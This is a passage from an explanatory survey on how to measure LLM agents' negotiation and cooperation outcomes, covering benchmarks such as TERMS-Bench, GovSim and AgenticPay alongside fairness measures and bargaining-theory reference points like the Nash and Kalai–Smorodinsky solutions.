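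The researchers know the program's type, but the agent does not. Every model played the same 1,800 games, so a model couldn't do better by meeting easier partners. In 600 of the games the seller's limit was above the buyer's, which left no price that both could accept.

In feasible games, where the buyer's limit is above the seller's, the difference between the two limits is the surplus to be divided. If the buyer would pay up to 120 and the seller would accept as little as 80, a buyer who pays 90 gets 30 of the 40 points of surplus, or 0.75. Zhang and colleagues average this fraction over games that end in agreement, and also over all feasible games, counting failures to agree as zero. Their *false agreement* rate is the share of infeasible games that end in a deal.

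The results for five of the 13 models and one simple rule show how much the deal rate leaves out. With each offer, the rule closes 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit.

| Agent | Deal rate in feasible games | Surplus in agreements | Surplus with failures as zero |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
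| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| 30% rule | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95% of the feasible deals, but the surplus they obtained ranged from 0.522 to 0.694. GLM-5.1 leads when only agreements are counted. Counting failures as zero puts Claude Opus 4.6 first, though its lead is within the margin of error. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model included as a weaker reference, did worse than the simple rule.

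Only Qwen3.6-Plus made any false agreements, in one game in 600 (0.17%). The false-agreement rate includes only mistakes that end in a deal. GLM-5.1 made no false agreements but broke a price limit or another hard rule in 1.33% of its games.

Zhang and colleagues made loss-making deals more visible by adding resale values and business costs. Across 192 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 as a merchant and missed 29% of the feasible profit, while GPT-4o mini missed 80%. GPT-4o mini walked away from 66% of the negotiations, and its rate of loss-making deals was 32.6%, so it was both too cautious and too careless. Average profit margins on closed deals did not show this, because they were similar for all the weakest agents.

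High surplus in TERMS-Bench is evidence of skill at serving one side, not of cooperation, because the price only determines how the two sides split the surplus. An agent that cared equally about both sides would have no reason to prefer one price between their limits to another. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, near the bottom of the ranking, took close to half the surplus on average, which could reflect weak bargaining or a preference for even splits.

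All 13 models obtained less surplus when the counterpart's messages gave informative hints about its stance than when they were muted. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents conceding too much after warm messages and reacting badly to pressure. That looks more like sensitivity to tone than a settled view of what price is fair, which makes weak bargaining a more plausible explanation for low payoffs in general.

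### A lake shared by five agents

Payoffs can also measure cooperation in games that never produce a binding deal. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. The agents choose their first catch before they have talked, and their later promises are not binding.

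The group can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, without shrinking the stock, for a total of 600 tons over 12 months. *Efficiency* is the group's total catch divided by 600, capped at 100%. (The true maximum is 650, because the agents could empty the lake in the last month.) If they empty it in the first month, they get 20 tons each and an efficiency of 16.7%. The *survival rate*, the share of runs that last all 12 months, is roughly equivalent to the agreement rate in a negotiation.

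Most of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024 emptied the resource almost at once. GPT-4o did best across the fishery and two equivalent settings, a pasture and a polluted river, with a survival rate of 53.3% and an efficiency of 55%. The four models with the highest survival rates overused the resource by 22% more when they could not communicate.

Survival is a poor measure of how well the group used the lake. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery game with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o survived all 12 months every time, but GPT-4-turbo's agents caught 120 tons each and GPT-4o's only 71.3. GPT-4o's agents held back so much that they wasted two fifths of the possible catch. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which also uses GovSim,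 combines the measures into one score that gives most weight to survival and low overuse, so a high score could reflect the same excessive restraint.

A collapse does not prove that the agents were greedy. GPT-4o mini's agents took 20 tons each in the first month and destroyed the fishery. When Curvo and colleagues added a sentence stating how much every agent could catch without shrinking the stock, the same model's agents caught the full 120 tons each. They may have failed to work out the limit before, although the sentence could also have hinted at how to behave.

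Piatti and colleagues found that models that did better on related reasoning tests also had longer survival times. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) covers eleven mostly newer models in a different shared-resource game. It reports that some models with near-perfect accuracy on several such tests still had shorter survival times, so competence alone does not explain the payoffs in that game.

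A selfish agent can also lower the group's average payoff. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents establish themselves for three months, then added a newcomer whose prompt told it to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The average catch per agent was 34.8 tons, compared with 66.0 in the ordinary game. To tell whether the newcomer gained by acting selfishly, one would also need to know its own catch.

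### What changes with more than two parties

TERMS-Bench and the games of Davidson, Hakimov, Sinha and their colleagues all have two parties, so subtracting one party's gain from the joint gain gives the other's gain. With three or more parties, the subtraction gives the others' combined gain, which can hide individual gains and losses. When the building site moves from North to Middle, for example, A loses 35 points, B gains 20 and C gains 5. Subtracting B's gain from the joint gain gives a combined loss of 30 points for A and C, even though C gained 5.

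A group's survival rate can hide the loss of individual members. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a harsher version of GovSim with eight models from 2025 and 2026. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings cannot cover them. In the standard game without agent-made laws, 72.5% of the 40 runs lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent left, but only 52.5% did so without anyone starving. The group therefore counted as surviving in eight runs where at least one member had starved. The 72.5% survival rate is higher than GPT-4o's in 2024, but the added food requirement makes the two figures hard to compare.

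Voting rules can also leave a party below its threshold. Suppose each disagreement payoff in the building game were 40 and two votes out of three were enough to pass a deal. A and C could then agree to build jointly at North over B's objection, with gains of 60 for A, −5 for B and 5 for C. The deal would count as a success in the agreement rate, and its joint gain of 60 would be the largest available. B would have lost because it was outvoted, not because it was generous or made a mistake.

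The number of parties also changes the baselines. An even share is a half with two parties and a third with three. If each party independently accepts a proposal with a probability of 90%, two parties both accept it 81% of the time, but six parties all accept it 53% of the time. A six-party game can therefore have a lower agreement rate because more parties have to accept, even if every agent is just as willing to compromise.

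## Measuring how fairly the gains are divided

The parties can achieve a high joint gain while one of them gets almost nothing, as B does when they build jointly at North. Researchers therefore also measure how evenly the parties share the gains. Most of these measures come from economics, where economists use the same formulas to compare incomes.

### Sum, minimum, product and Gini

For n parties with gains g₁ to gₙ and an average gain of ḡ, the usual measures are:

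- utilitarian welfare, the sum of the gains: Σ gᵢ
- egalitarian welfare, the smallest gain: min gᵢ
- Nash welfare, the product of the gains: Π gᵢ
- the Gini coefficient: Σᵢ Σⱼ |gᵢ − gⱼ| / (2n²ḡ)

Utilitarian welfare is another name for the joint gain. The Gini coefficient adds up the differences in gain between all pairs of parties, counting each pair twice, and divides by twice the square of the number of parties times the average gain. At North, the gains are 70, 5 and 15, so the differences are 65, 55 and 10. They add up to 130, or 260 when counted twice, and dividing by 2 × 9 × 30 = 540 gives 0.48.

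A Gini of 0 means that all gains are equal. If one of n parties takes all the gains, the Gini is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 with three parties and 0.83 with six. Ginis from games of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

These are the results for the five acceptable deals in the building game:

| Deal | Gains (A, B, C) | Sum | Minimum | Product | Gini |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| North, jointly | 70, 5, 15 | 90 | 5 | 5,250 | 0.48 |
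| Middle, jointly | 35, 25, 20 | 80 | 20 | 17,500 | 0.13 |
| South, jointly | 25, 25, 25 | 75 | 25 | 15,625 | 0 |
| Middle, separately | 15, 5, 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| South, separately | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 5 | 125 | 0 |

North has the highest sum, Middle the highest product and South the highest minimum. All three joint deals are Pareto-efficient, so the choice between them depends on how much weight the smaller gains deserve.

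The product depends on proportional changes. Moving from South to Middle raises A's gain by 40% and lowers C's by 20%, so the product rises by 12% (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12). Moving from Middle to North doubles A's gain but cuts B's by 80% and C's by 25%, so the product falls by 70%.

Bargaining theory derives the product of the parties' payoffs from a set of axioms. The product is useful in practice because it falls to zero if any party gains nothing. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) computes the largest possible sum and product of payoffs as the best results a central planner could achieve for the group. To find the largest product, it maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs, which ranks deals in the same order. Zero has no logarithm, so every payoff must be at least slightly above zero.

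One measure between the sum and the minimum is the generalized Gini welfare function, which appears in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It sorts the gains from smallest to largest and takes their weighted average, with weights that never increase along the list. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the smallest gain gives the minimum. With weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, Middle scores 25.5, South 25 and North 24.75. With steeper weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, South leads with 25, followed by Middle with 24.2 and North with 19.2.

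### Three traps

A Gini computed on raw scores is usually too low. At North, the raw scores are 100, 35 and 45. The differences between the parties are the same as before, but the average is 60 instead of 30, so the Gini is 0.24 instead of 0.48. If the designer added 100 points to every score and every disagreement payoff, the parties would face the same choices, but the raw-score Gini would fall to 0.09.

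Using gains solves this problem, but the measures can be misleading when somebody loses from a deal. Building separately at North gives gains of 50, −15 and −5. The Gini is 1.44, well above its normal maximum, and the product is 3,750 because multiplying two losses gives a positive number. Researchers should therefore exclude such deals before comparing the rest.

A bad deal can also have a low Gini. Building separately at South and building jointly there both have a Gini of 0, but each party gains 5 points by building separately and 25 by building jointly. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found this pattern in ten-round games between pairs of language-model agents. Payoffs were most equal when both agents cooperated and when neither did, and least equal when one exploited the other. A small payoff gap is therefore not enough to show prosocial behavior,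 although studies often interpret it that way. Studies that report a Gini should also report the parties' total gain or the lowest gain among them.

The third trap is the choice of units. As the previous section showed, the sum stops favoring North if the designer halves all of A's points, including its disagreement payoff. The ranking by smallest gain changes too:

| Deal | Gains (A, B, C) | Sum | Minimum | Product |
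|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| North, jointly | 35, 5, 15 | 55 | 5 | 2,625 |
| Middle, jointly | 17.5, 25, 20 | 62.5 | 17.5 | 8,750 |
| South, jointly | 12.5, 25, 25 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 7,812.5 |

Middle now has the highest minimum instead of South, and South's Gini coefficient rises to 0.13, above Middle's 0.08. Only the product ranks the deals in the same order as before, because it halves for every deal.

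Dividing each party's gain by the most it could gain in any acceptable deal would put all three gains on a scale from 0 to 1. But this is also a choice of units, and it leads to yet another result, with the highest sum at South and the highest minimum at Middle.

The sum, the minimum and the Gini depend on units because they compare one party's points with another's. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an alternative, *envy-freeness*, which avoids such comparisons. A division is envy-free if no party, judging by its own values, would rather have another's share.

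The best division in the Deal or No Deal example from the previous section is envy-free, because the first agent values its own items at 9 and the other's at 1, while the second values its own at 7 and the other's at 3. This test doesn't work for a building site, because the parties all receive the same site and have no separate shares to compare. Envy-freeness may also differ from what people mean by fairness. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* cites experiments in which equal payoffs often predicted people's fairness judgments better than envy-freeness did.

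### Inequality in the six-party game

García and colleagues added the Gini to their replication of the six-party harbor game, because a deal can pass there even if one party falls below its threshold. They expected greedy and adversarial agents to produce more unequal deals than compromising ones. These are the average Ginis of the final proposals, with 10 games per variant and models from 2024:

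| Variant | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compromising | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Greedy | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Untargeted adversary | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Targeted adversary | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The greedy games had the highest inequality, as expected. However, few of them ended in an acceptable deal, so most of these Gini coefficients measure divisions that never took effect. García and colleagues attribute the high figures to unacceptable proposals.

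The adversarial games looked like the compromising ones, which fits what García and colleagues suspect, that the company's agent responds little to the other agents.

The Gini could also fail to reveal successful sabotage, because it doesn't show which party lost points. In the "mixed site" deal, the union scores 71, about 10 points above the average. An adversary that lowered the union's score by 10 points would make the scores more equal, and the Gini would fall from 0.098 to 0.090.

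García and colleagues' formula refers to the agents' "gains", but their figures appear to use raw scores. They report Gini coefficients between 0.04 and 0.26 for all acceptable deals in this game. The "onshore" deal, which satisfies all six parties, has a Gini coefficient of 0.07 on raw scores but 0.44 on gains.

GPT-4o mini's compromising agents divided the points about as evenly as a typical acceptable deal would, and about as evenly as if they had reached no deal. On raw scores, their Gini was 0.14, compared with an average of 0.14 for the acceptable deals and 0.15 for the six disagreement payoffs.

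Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tracked the sum, minimum and product of the parties' raw scores during the talks to check whether agents were raising the group's total at one party's expense. The minimum and product largely followed the sum, falling over time for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model that negotiated badly, and rising for a stronger one. The researchers conclude that no single party was dominating the games.

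The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because the three measures tend to rise together when agents replace bad deals with better ones. In the building game, switching from separate to joint building at South raises all three. The measures diverge when agents choose among good deals, such as the joint deals at Middle and North.

The product of raw scores can also be higher for a deal that leaves one party below its threshold. In the six-party game, the mixed site has a higher sum and a higher raw-score product than the onshore deal, even though it leaves the environmental group 3 points short. The minimum score is higher under the onshore deal, at 51 points compared with 47 for the mixed site.

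### Efficient deals and fair deals in AgenticPay

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a benchmark that tests efficiency and fairness together. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. They range from one buyer and one seller to markets with several buyers, sellers and products. The same model plays both buyers and sellers.

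The agents see pictures and descriptions of a product and negotiate a contract that covers the price and other terms, such as delivery time or the length of a lease. Each side has private values for these terms. To reach a deal, both agents must submit identical contracts within 20 rounds, and the deal is valid only if neither side loses from it.

The price only divides value between the two sides, while trades on the other terms can create value. Because all values are in dollars, adding the two sides' gains is more meaningful here than in a game with arbitrary points.

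Liu and colleagues divide each side's gain by the largest joint gain possible in the task. This gives a buyer's share r_b and a seller's share r_s, which add up to 1 for a fully efficient deal between one buyer and one seller. Their main score for a valid deal in round t is

0.99ᵗ⁻¹ × (20 + 80 × 4 × r_b × r_s)

The score reaches 100 if the agents split the full gain equally in the first round. Splitting the full gain 80 to 20 in that round scores 71.2, while splitting only 60% of it equally scores 48.8, so a larger total gain can outweigh a less equal split.

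The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 42.3. Running out of time rarely caused low scores, since it happened in at most 8.2% of tasks for any of the five models. The agreed contracts achieved on average only 57% to 67% of the possible joint gain.

To separate efficiency from fairness, Liu and colleagues counted the deals within 5 percentage points of the largest joint gain. They then counted how many of these also had a product r_b × r_s of at least 0.20:

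| Model | Near the Pareto front | Also fair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.2% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.5% | 8.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the Pareto front more often than GPT-5.4, but only 40% of its efficient deals were also fair, compared with 56% of GPT-5.4's. No model reached deals that were both efficient and fair more than 8.9% of the time. The fairness standard is somewhat loose, because a fully efficient deal meets it even if one side gets 72% of the gain.

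Liu and colleagues describe inefficiency and unfairness as independent failures. The figures show that efficient deals are often unfair, but not how many inefficient deals were evenly split, so they can't establish that the two failures are unrelated.

The choice of welfare measure changed the rankings only slightly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first on the sum, minimum and product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked just ahead of GPT-5.4 on all three, although GPT-5.4 had the higher main score. For each of the five models, the side that did worse received 24% to 29% of the total gain.

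Assumptions about what the parties value mattered more at the top of the ranking. Liu and colleagues rescored the same contracts, assuming that improvements in non-price terms bring diminishing benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the product, 0.071 to 0.068. Unlike a change of units, the new assumption changes the parties' preferences, so even the product can give a different ranking.

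### Equal shares and contributions

All these fairness measures treat an equal split as the ideal, or at least favor it when the total stays the same. But when the parties have different disagreement payoffs, an equal split of points gives them unequal gains. Suppose A's disagreement payoff rises from 30 to 50. Building jointly at South still gives every party 55 points, but the gains are now 5, 25 and 25, with a Gini of 0.24. Middle gives more equal gains of 15, 25 and 20, with a Gini of 0.11.

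An observer who wants equal scores would choose South, while one who wants equal gains would choose Middle. A could have had 50 points without the others, which is a better fallback than theirs. Measuring gains lets A keep that advantage, while measuring only final scores leaves it out.

Contributions can differ too. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a game called *Escape Room*, in which one agent must pay 1 point to pull a lever so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. Splitting the 10 points equally would leave the agent at the lever with 4, after subtracting the point it paid, and the other with 5.

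The *Shapley value* divides a joint gain according to what each party adds. Let v(S) be the gain that a group S can achieve on its own. Party i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. In other words, imagine that the parties join one at a time, credit each with the amount by which the total rises when it joins, and average this credit over every possible order.

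*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists three properties that make this division fair. Parties that contribute equally receive equal credit, a party that adds nothing receives nothing, and the credits add up to the total. A party that lowers the total can receive negative credit.

In the building game, a deal requires all three parties. The last party to join therefore adds the full 90 points available at North, and the others add none. Each party is last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 30.

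None of the six deals gives each party 30 points. The parties could reach this division only if they chose North and A gave 25 points to B and 15 to C. Each would then have 5 points more than at South, but scoreable games usually don't allow such transfers.

The Shapley value can divide the gains unequally. In the six-party game, a deal needs the company, the ministry and at least three of the other four parties. If every group that can pass a deal gained the same total, the company and the ministry would each receive 30% and the other four 10% each. The company's larger share would come from the veto the designer gave it, and some people would call this power rather than contribution.

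### Paying agents for what they add

Hua and colleagues built Shapley-Coop, a procedure in which self-interested agents negotiate payments based on their contributions. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others, then asks for payment or offers compensation. The agents exchange proposals in a fixed format and give reasons for accepting or refusing them. After the task, they estimate what each one contributed and negotiate a final division of the rewards.

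In Escape Room, the joint gain is 9 and each agent's Shapley value is 4.5, so the agent that earns 10 should pay the other 5.5. Hua and colleagues tested this game with DeepSeek-V3 (released in December 2024). Without negotiation, the agents consistently failed to cooperate, and ordinary negotiation helped only sometimes. When the agents reasoned about payments before acting, they cooperated but often divided the gain unfairly, and the first agent to reach an agreement could gain too much. The full procedure brought the payoffs close to the Shapley values.

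In the four-agent game *Raid Battle*, private rewards conflict with useful work. Each agent earns 2 points for attacking a monster but only 0.5 for healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attacks. Agents concentrated on attacking under ordinary negotiation, but with the full procedure they shared the job of drawing attacks and performed better as a team. Without the final division, the agent that drew most of the attacks was under-rewarded by 4.52% and 6.26% at the two easier levels.

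Contributions are harder to measure in realistic work. Hua and colleagues also used a simulated software company and compared each role's reward with a benchmark range for its contribution, based on its code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. Most rewards were within 6 percentage points of that range. On one project, however, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25% of the reward, although their benchmark contributions were 5.0% to 11.7% and 30.9% to 47.1%, respectively.

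The formula that Hua and colleagues give for the final division also has a problem. For every group, it uses the agent's contribution to the full team instead of its contribution to that group, so the average is always the full-team contribution. In Escape Room, that contribution is 9 for each agent if neither can gain anything alone, so the formula would credit the two agents with a total of 18 points when only 9 are available. The agents still have to negotiate the actual payments, which may correct the error.

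### Fair outcomes from selfish agents

Agents can reach a fair outcome without valuing fairness. Hua and colleagues designed their agents to pursue their own rewards, and the even division in Escape Room came from a procedure that made cooperation serve each agent's own interests.

Selfish agents can also produce equal outcomes without such a procedure. In the building game, a greedy C asks for the perfectly equal deal at South, while a compromising C asks for North, the most unequal of the three joint deals.

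Agents' instructions also make the results harder to interpret. The compromising agents in the six-party game are instructed to seek a balanced agreement, so an even division could reflect obedience. Under AgenticPay's basic prompts, the buyer should look for a good deal and the seller should maximize profit "while being reasonable". An agent that takes 80% of the gain lowers its fairness score by roughly following its prompt.

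## Comparing deals with game-theoretic optima

Researchers can use fairness measures to rank deals, but not to determine which deal the parties should have reached. For that, they often measure how far the agents' deal is from a *reference point*, the outcome that bargaining theory selects for a particular game. Reference points differ in their assumptions about what the parties know, what they want and how they make offers, so a deal can match one reference point but not another.

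### The Pareto front

Comparing a deal with the Pareto front requires the weakest assumptions, because the front depends only on how each party ranks the deals. The comparison shows only whether the deal is on the front.

One way to turn this test into a distance is to measure how much larger all the gains could have been at the same time. In the building game, parties that build separately at South gain 5 points each, but they would gain 25 each if they built there jointly. They therefore get 20% of what they could all have had at once.

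As the joint deal at North shows, we can infer little about fairness or motive from the fact that a deal is on the Pareto front. Deals also tend to qualify more easily as the number of parties grows, because an alternative cannot rule out a deal if it would leave even one party worse off.

When researchers can't list every deal, they can trace the front by setting a minimum payoff for each party, finding the best contract that meets the minimums, and repeating with different minimums. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) uses this method to judge contracts between language-model agents. It computes one front for simple contracts and another for contracts with contingent terms, which apply only if a particular event occurs.

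When nothing depended on chance, the agents' contracts were fairly efficient, and some were on the Pareto front. When a lot depended on chance, the contracts were not reliably efficient, and in one such environment only 3 of 9 pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides. A contract can be close to the front for simple contracts but well below the front for contingent contracts, so the measured distance depends on which deals the researchers count as possible.

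### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived a single solution for two bargainers from a short list of conditions, or axioms. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, name four:

- *Pareto efficiency*: the solution is on the Pareto front.
- *Symmetry*: parties in interchangeable positions get equal gains.
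- *Scale invariance*: changing the units of one party's points does not change the chosen deal.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing a deal that was not the solution does not change the solution.

Choosing the largest product of gains is the only rule that always meets all four conditions, even with more than two parties. This result applies when the parties can also agree to draw lots between deals. The building game doesn't allow that, but allowing it would not change the answer, because no lottery gives expected gains with a larger product than building jointly at Middle.

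The product can also measure how far a deal is from the Nash solution. North's product of 5,250 is 30% of Middle's 17,500, but this overstates the gap because multiplying three gains compounds any shortfall. If every party's gain were half its gain at Middle, the product would be one eighth as large. Taking the cube root corrects for this and puts North at 67% of the Nash solution and South at 96%. With n parties, the correction is the nth root, and researchers who report a percentage of the Nash optimum should state whether they took the root.

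Singh and colleagues evaluate a system that generates divisions of payoffs without negotiating. They measure how close its divisions are to the Nash solution, which they call Nash efficiency. The system reached 99.45% on artificial problems with exactly computable solutions. On data from human negotiations, it reached 88.67% for Deal or No Deal and 54.24% for CaSiNo, in which people bargain over camping supplies. They point out that classical methods need the whole Pareto front, which is unavailable for such data. The designer of a scoreable game can compute the front because they know every score.

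The Nash solution also depends on the disagreement payoffs. Suppose an outside offer raises C's disagreement payoff from 30 to 45. C's gains fall to 0 at North, 5 at Middle and 10 at South, so the three products become 0, 4,375 and 6,250. The Nash solution moves from Middle to South, which gives C a higher payoff because C now has a better alternative to a deal. A group that still chose Middle would now score 89% of the optimum, using the cube root of the products, even though its deal had not changed.

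### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different solution for two bargainers. Their solution drops the independence condition and compares each party's gain with the most it could gain in any acceptable deal. It is the efficient point at which all parties get the same fraction of their maximum gain. A short list of deals may contain no such point, so a practical version picks the deal in which the smallest fraction any party gets is highest.

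In the original building game, the largest possible gains are 70 for A, 25 for B and 25 for C. North gives B 20% of its maximum and South gives A 36%, while Middle gives every party at least 50%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is therefore Middle, the same as the Nash solution.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ once C's disagreement payoff is 45. C's maximum gain is then 10 points, so Middle gives A and C each 50% of their maximum gains, while South still gives A only 36%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore stays at Middle, but the Nash solution moves to South.

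North affects this result even though neither solution selects it. If North were unavailable, A's maximum would fall from 70 to 35. South would then give A 71% of its maximum, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would switch to South. The Nash solution is South with or without North. The agents' behavior can't show whether a higher maximum strengthens A's claim. An evaluator who thinks it does has a reason to use Kalai–Smorodinsky, and one who thinks the maximum is irrelevant has a reason to use Nash.

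### Offers and delays

Neither solution depends on how the parties bargain, but an *equilibrium* does, because it is a set of strategies in which no party could do better by changing only its own strategy. In economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum. Each round of delay multiplies the value of party i's share by a discount factor δᵢ between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 for a patient party.

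Each proposer offers the other party just enough to make accepting as good as waiting. If x is party 1's share when it proposes and y is party 2's share when it proposes, then

1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x

Solving for x gives

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 53%. If party 1's discount factor falls to 0.4, party 1 gets only 16%, even when it proposes first.

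Singh and colleagues note that the outcome approaches the Nash solution as both parties become more patient. Two very patient, entirely selfish bargainers would therefore reach a deal close to that solution, so such a deal is not evidence that either party cares about the other.

Impatience can also make selfish parties look accommodating. Suppose three selfish parties play the building game over two rounds. C proposes first, and A makes the final proposal if anybody refuses. In the final round, A would propose North and gain 70. If a round of delay halves every gain, waiting is worth 35 points to A, so A would refuse South but accept Middle, and C proposes Middle. If delay reduces gains by only a tenth, waiting is worth 63 points to A, and C can get nothing better than North.

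Rubinstein's two-party game has a single *subgame perfect* equilibrium, meaning one in which no party relies on a threat that it wouldn't carry out. Other rules allow many subgame perfect equilibria. Suppose A, B and C each write down a deal, and it takes effect only if all three have written the same one. Each of the five acceptable deals is then an equilibrium, because a party that changed its entry alone would block the deal and end up with 30 points. Building separately at South, for 5 points each, and building jointly at Middle are both equilibria. Researchers who use equilibrium as a target therefore need to say which one they mean.

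### Deals that a coalition would overturn

With three or more parties, some of them may do better by making a deal without the rest. A deal is in the *core* if no group has the power to make another deal that leaves all its members better off. The building game requires everybody's consent, so no pair can make a deal alone, and the core consists of the three joint deals.

If two of the three votes were enough, B and C could replace North with Middle, where both score higher. The core would shrink to Middle and South. In the earlier example of majority voting, A and C chose North over B's objection. That deal would be unstable, because C scores 5 points more by voting with B for Middle.

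The core can also be empty. When three parties divide a fixed sum by majority vote, any two can outvote the third and take its share, so for every division, some pair would gain by switching to another. In the six-party harbor game, the company and the ministry each have a veto, so no group can overturn a deal unless both gain from the change.

### Efficient deals in the harbor game

García and colleagues used the Pareto front to analyze the harbor game and three other games from the same benchmark, which have different parties and scores. The last column gives the range of the six parties' average score across the acceptable deals.

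| Game | Acceptable deals | Efficient deals among them | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 77 | 62 (81%) | 51.5 to 69.8 |
| Game 1 | 57 | 47 (82%) | 56.3 to 72.3 |
| Game 2 | 66 | 50 (76%) | 46.5 to 66.3 |
| Game 3 | 89 | 34 (38%) | 54.2 to 85.7 |

This analysis replaces the scores of every unacceptable deal with the disagreement payoffs, because the parties receive those when a deal fails. Without that step, 705 of the 720 deals in the base game would be efficient, which shows that the efficiency test excludes few deals when six parties have conflicting interests.

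García and colleagues conclude that the game becomes almost zero-sum once the agents reach the acceptable deals. In their view, the agents then have no room for further optimization and only need to find an acceptable deal.

Game 3 doesn't fit this conclusion, because in 55 of its 89 acceptable deals, the parties could make someone better off without making anyone worse off. The results caption places all acceptable deals on the Pareto front, which contradicts the counts for all four games.

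The conclusion is also wrong for the base game. The average score varies by 18.3 points across acceptable deals, so the total for the six parties varies by about 110 points. In a zero-sum game, the total would stay the same. The deals differ proportionally more in how far they exceed the parties' thresholds, which average 46.8 points. The average gain over the threshold is about 5 points in the lowest-scoring acceptable deal and 23 in the highest.

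This holds whether or not the lowest-scoring deal is efficient. If it is inefficient, the parties can improve it without making anyone worse off. If it is efficient, the total varies among efficient deals, as in the building game, where their joint gains are 75, 80 and 90.

For 62 of the 77 acceptable deals in the base game, the parties can increase the total score only if at least one of them accepts a lower score. Raising the total in these cases is a harder test of cooperation than finding a change that everybody welcomes.

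García and colleagues also state that every acceptable deal dominates failure, meaning that it leaves nobody worse off, but this isn't true of deals that pass despite one party's objection. For example, the environmental group scores 47 at the mixed site but would receive 50 if the talks failed.

### What the agents could not have known

A researcher who computes the Nash solution has every party's score sheet, while each agent sees only its own. The agents could tell one another their scores, but they have reasons to lie. If C persuades the others that its disagreement payoff is 45 when it is 30, a group that follows the Nash solution will choose South instead of Middle, and C will gain 25 points instead of 20. A can get North in the same way by claiming a disagreement payoff of 60. If A claims 70 and C claims 50, no deal satisfies both claims, and the group loses a joint gain of at least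 75.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered one buyer and one seller of a single object, each of whom knows only their own valuation. They proved that, without an outside subsidy, no procedure can guarantee that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more while also giving both sides a reason to be honest and to take part.

The unavoidable loss can be large. If each side's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the best possible procedure trades only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 25, and it captures about 84% of the available gains. An evaluator who knew both valuations would report a shortfall of about 16% even for agents that bargained as well as possible.

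Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the theorem's assumption that extra money is worth the same to a party however much money that party already has, and found that efficient trade is then sometimes possible. Scoreable games usually have no payments, so the 84% figure doesn't apply to them. But parties in these games still have an incentive to conceal or misstate their preferences, so a full-information optimum is an upper bound that even ideal agents may not reach.

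### A supply-chain game with private demand

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses a benchmark that accounts for private information. A seller and a buyer negotiate an order quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller 30 to produce and sells for 60 in shops. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller considers the two equally likely. The prompts give both agents the discount factors and a limit of ten rounds.

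The study calculates two reference points. One is Rubinstein's solution for a seller who knows the demand. The other is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other side's offers. A buyer with low demand can reveal this by proposing terms that a buyer with high demand would not want to imitate.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 2,160 games against copies of themselves. Efficiency is the two sides' combined surplus as a share of the largest surplus possible.

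| | Agreements | Average rounds | Efficiency | Efficiency after discounting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Language models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
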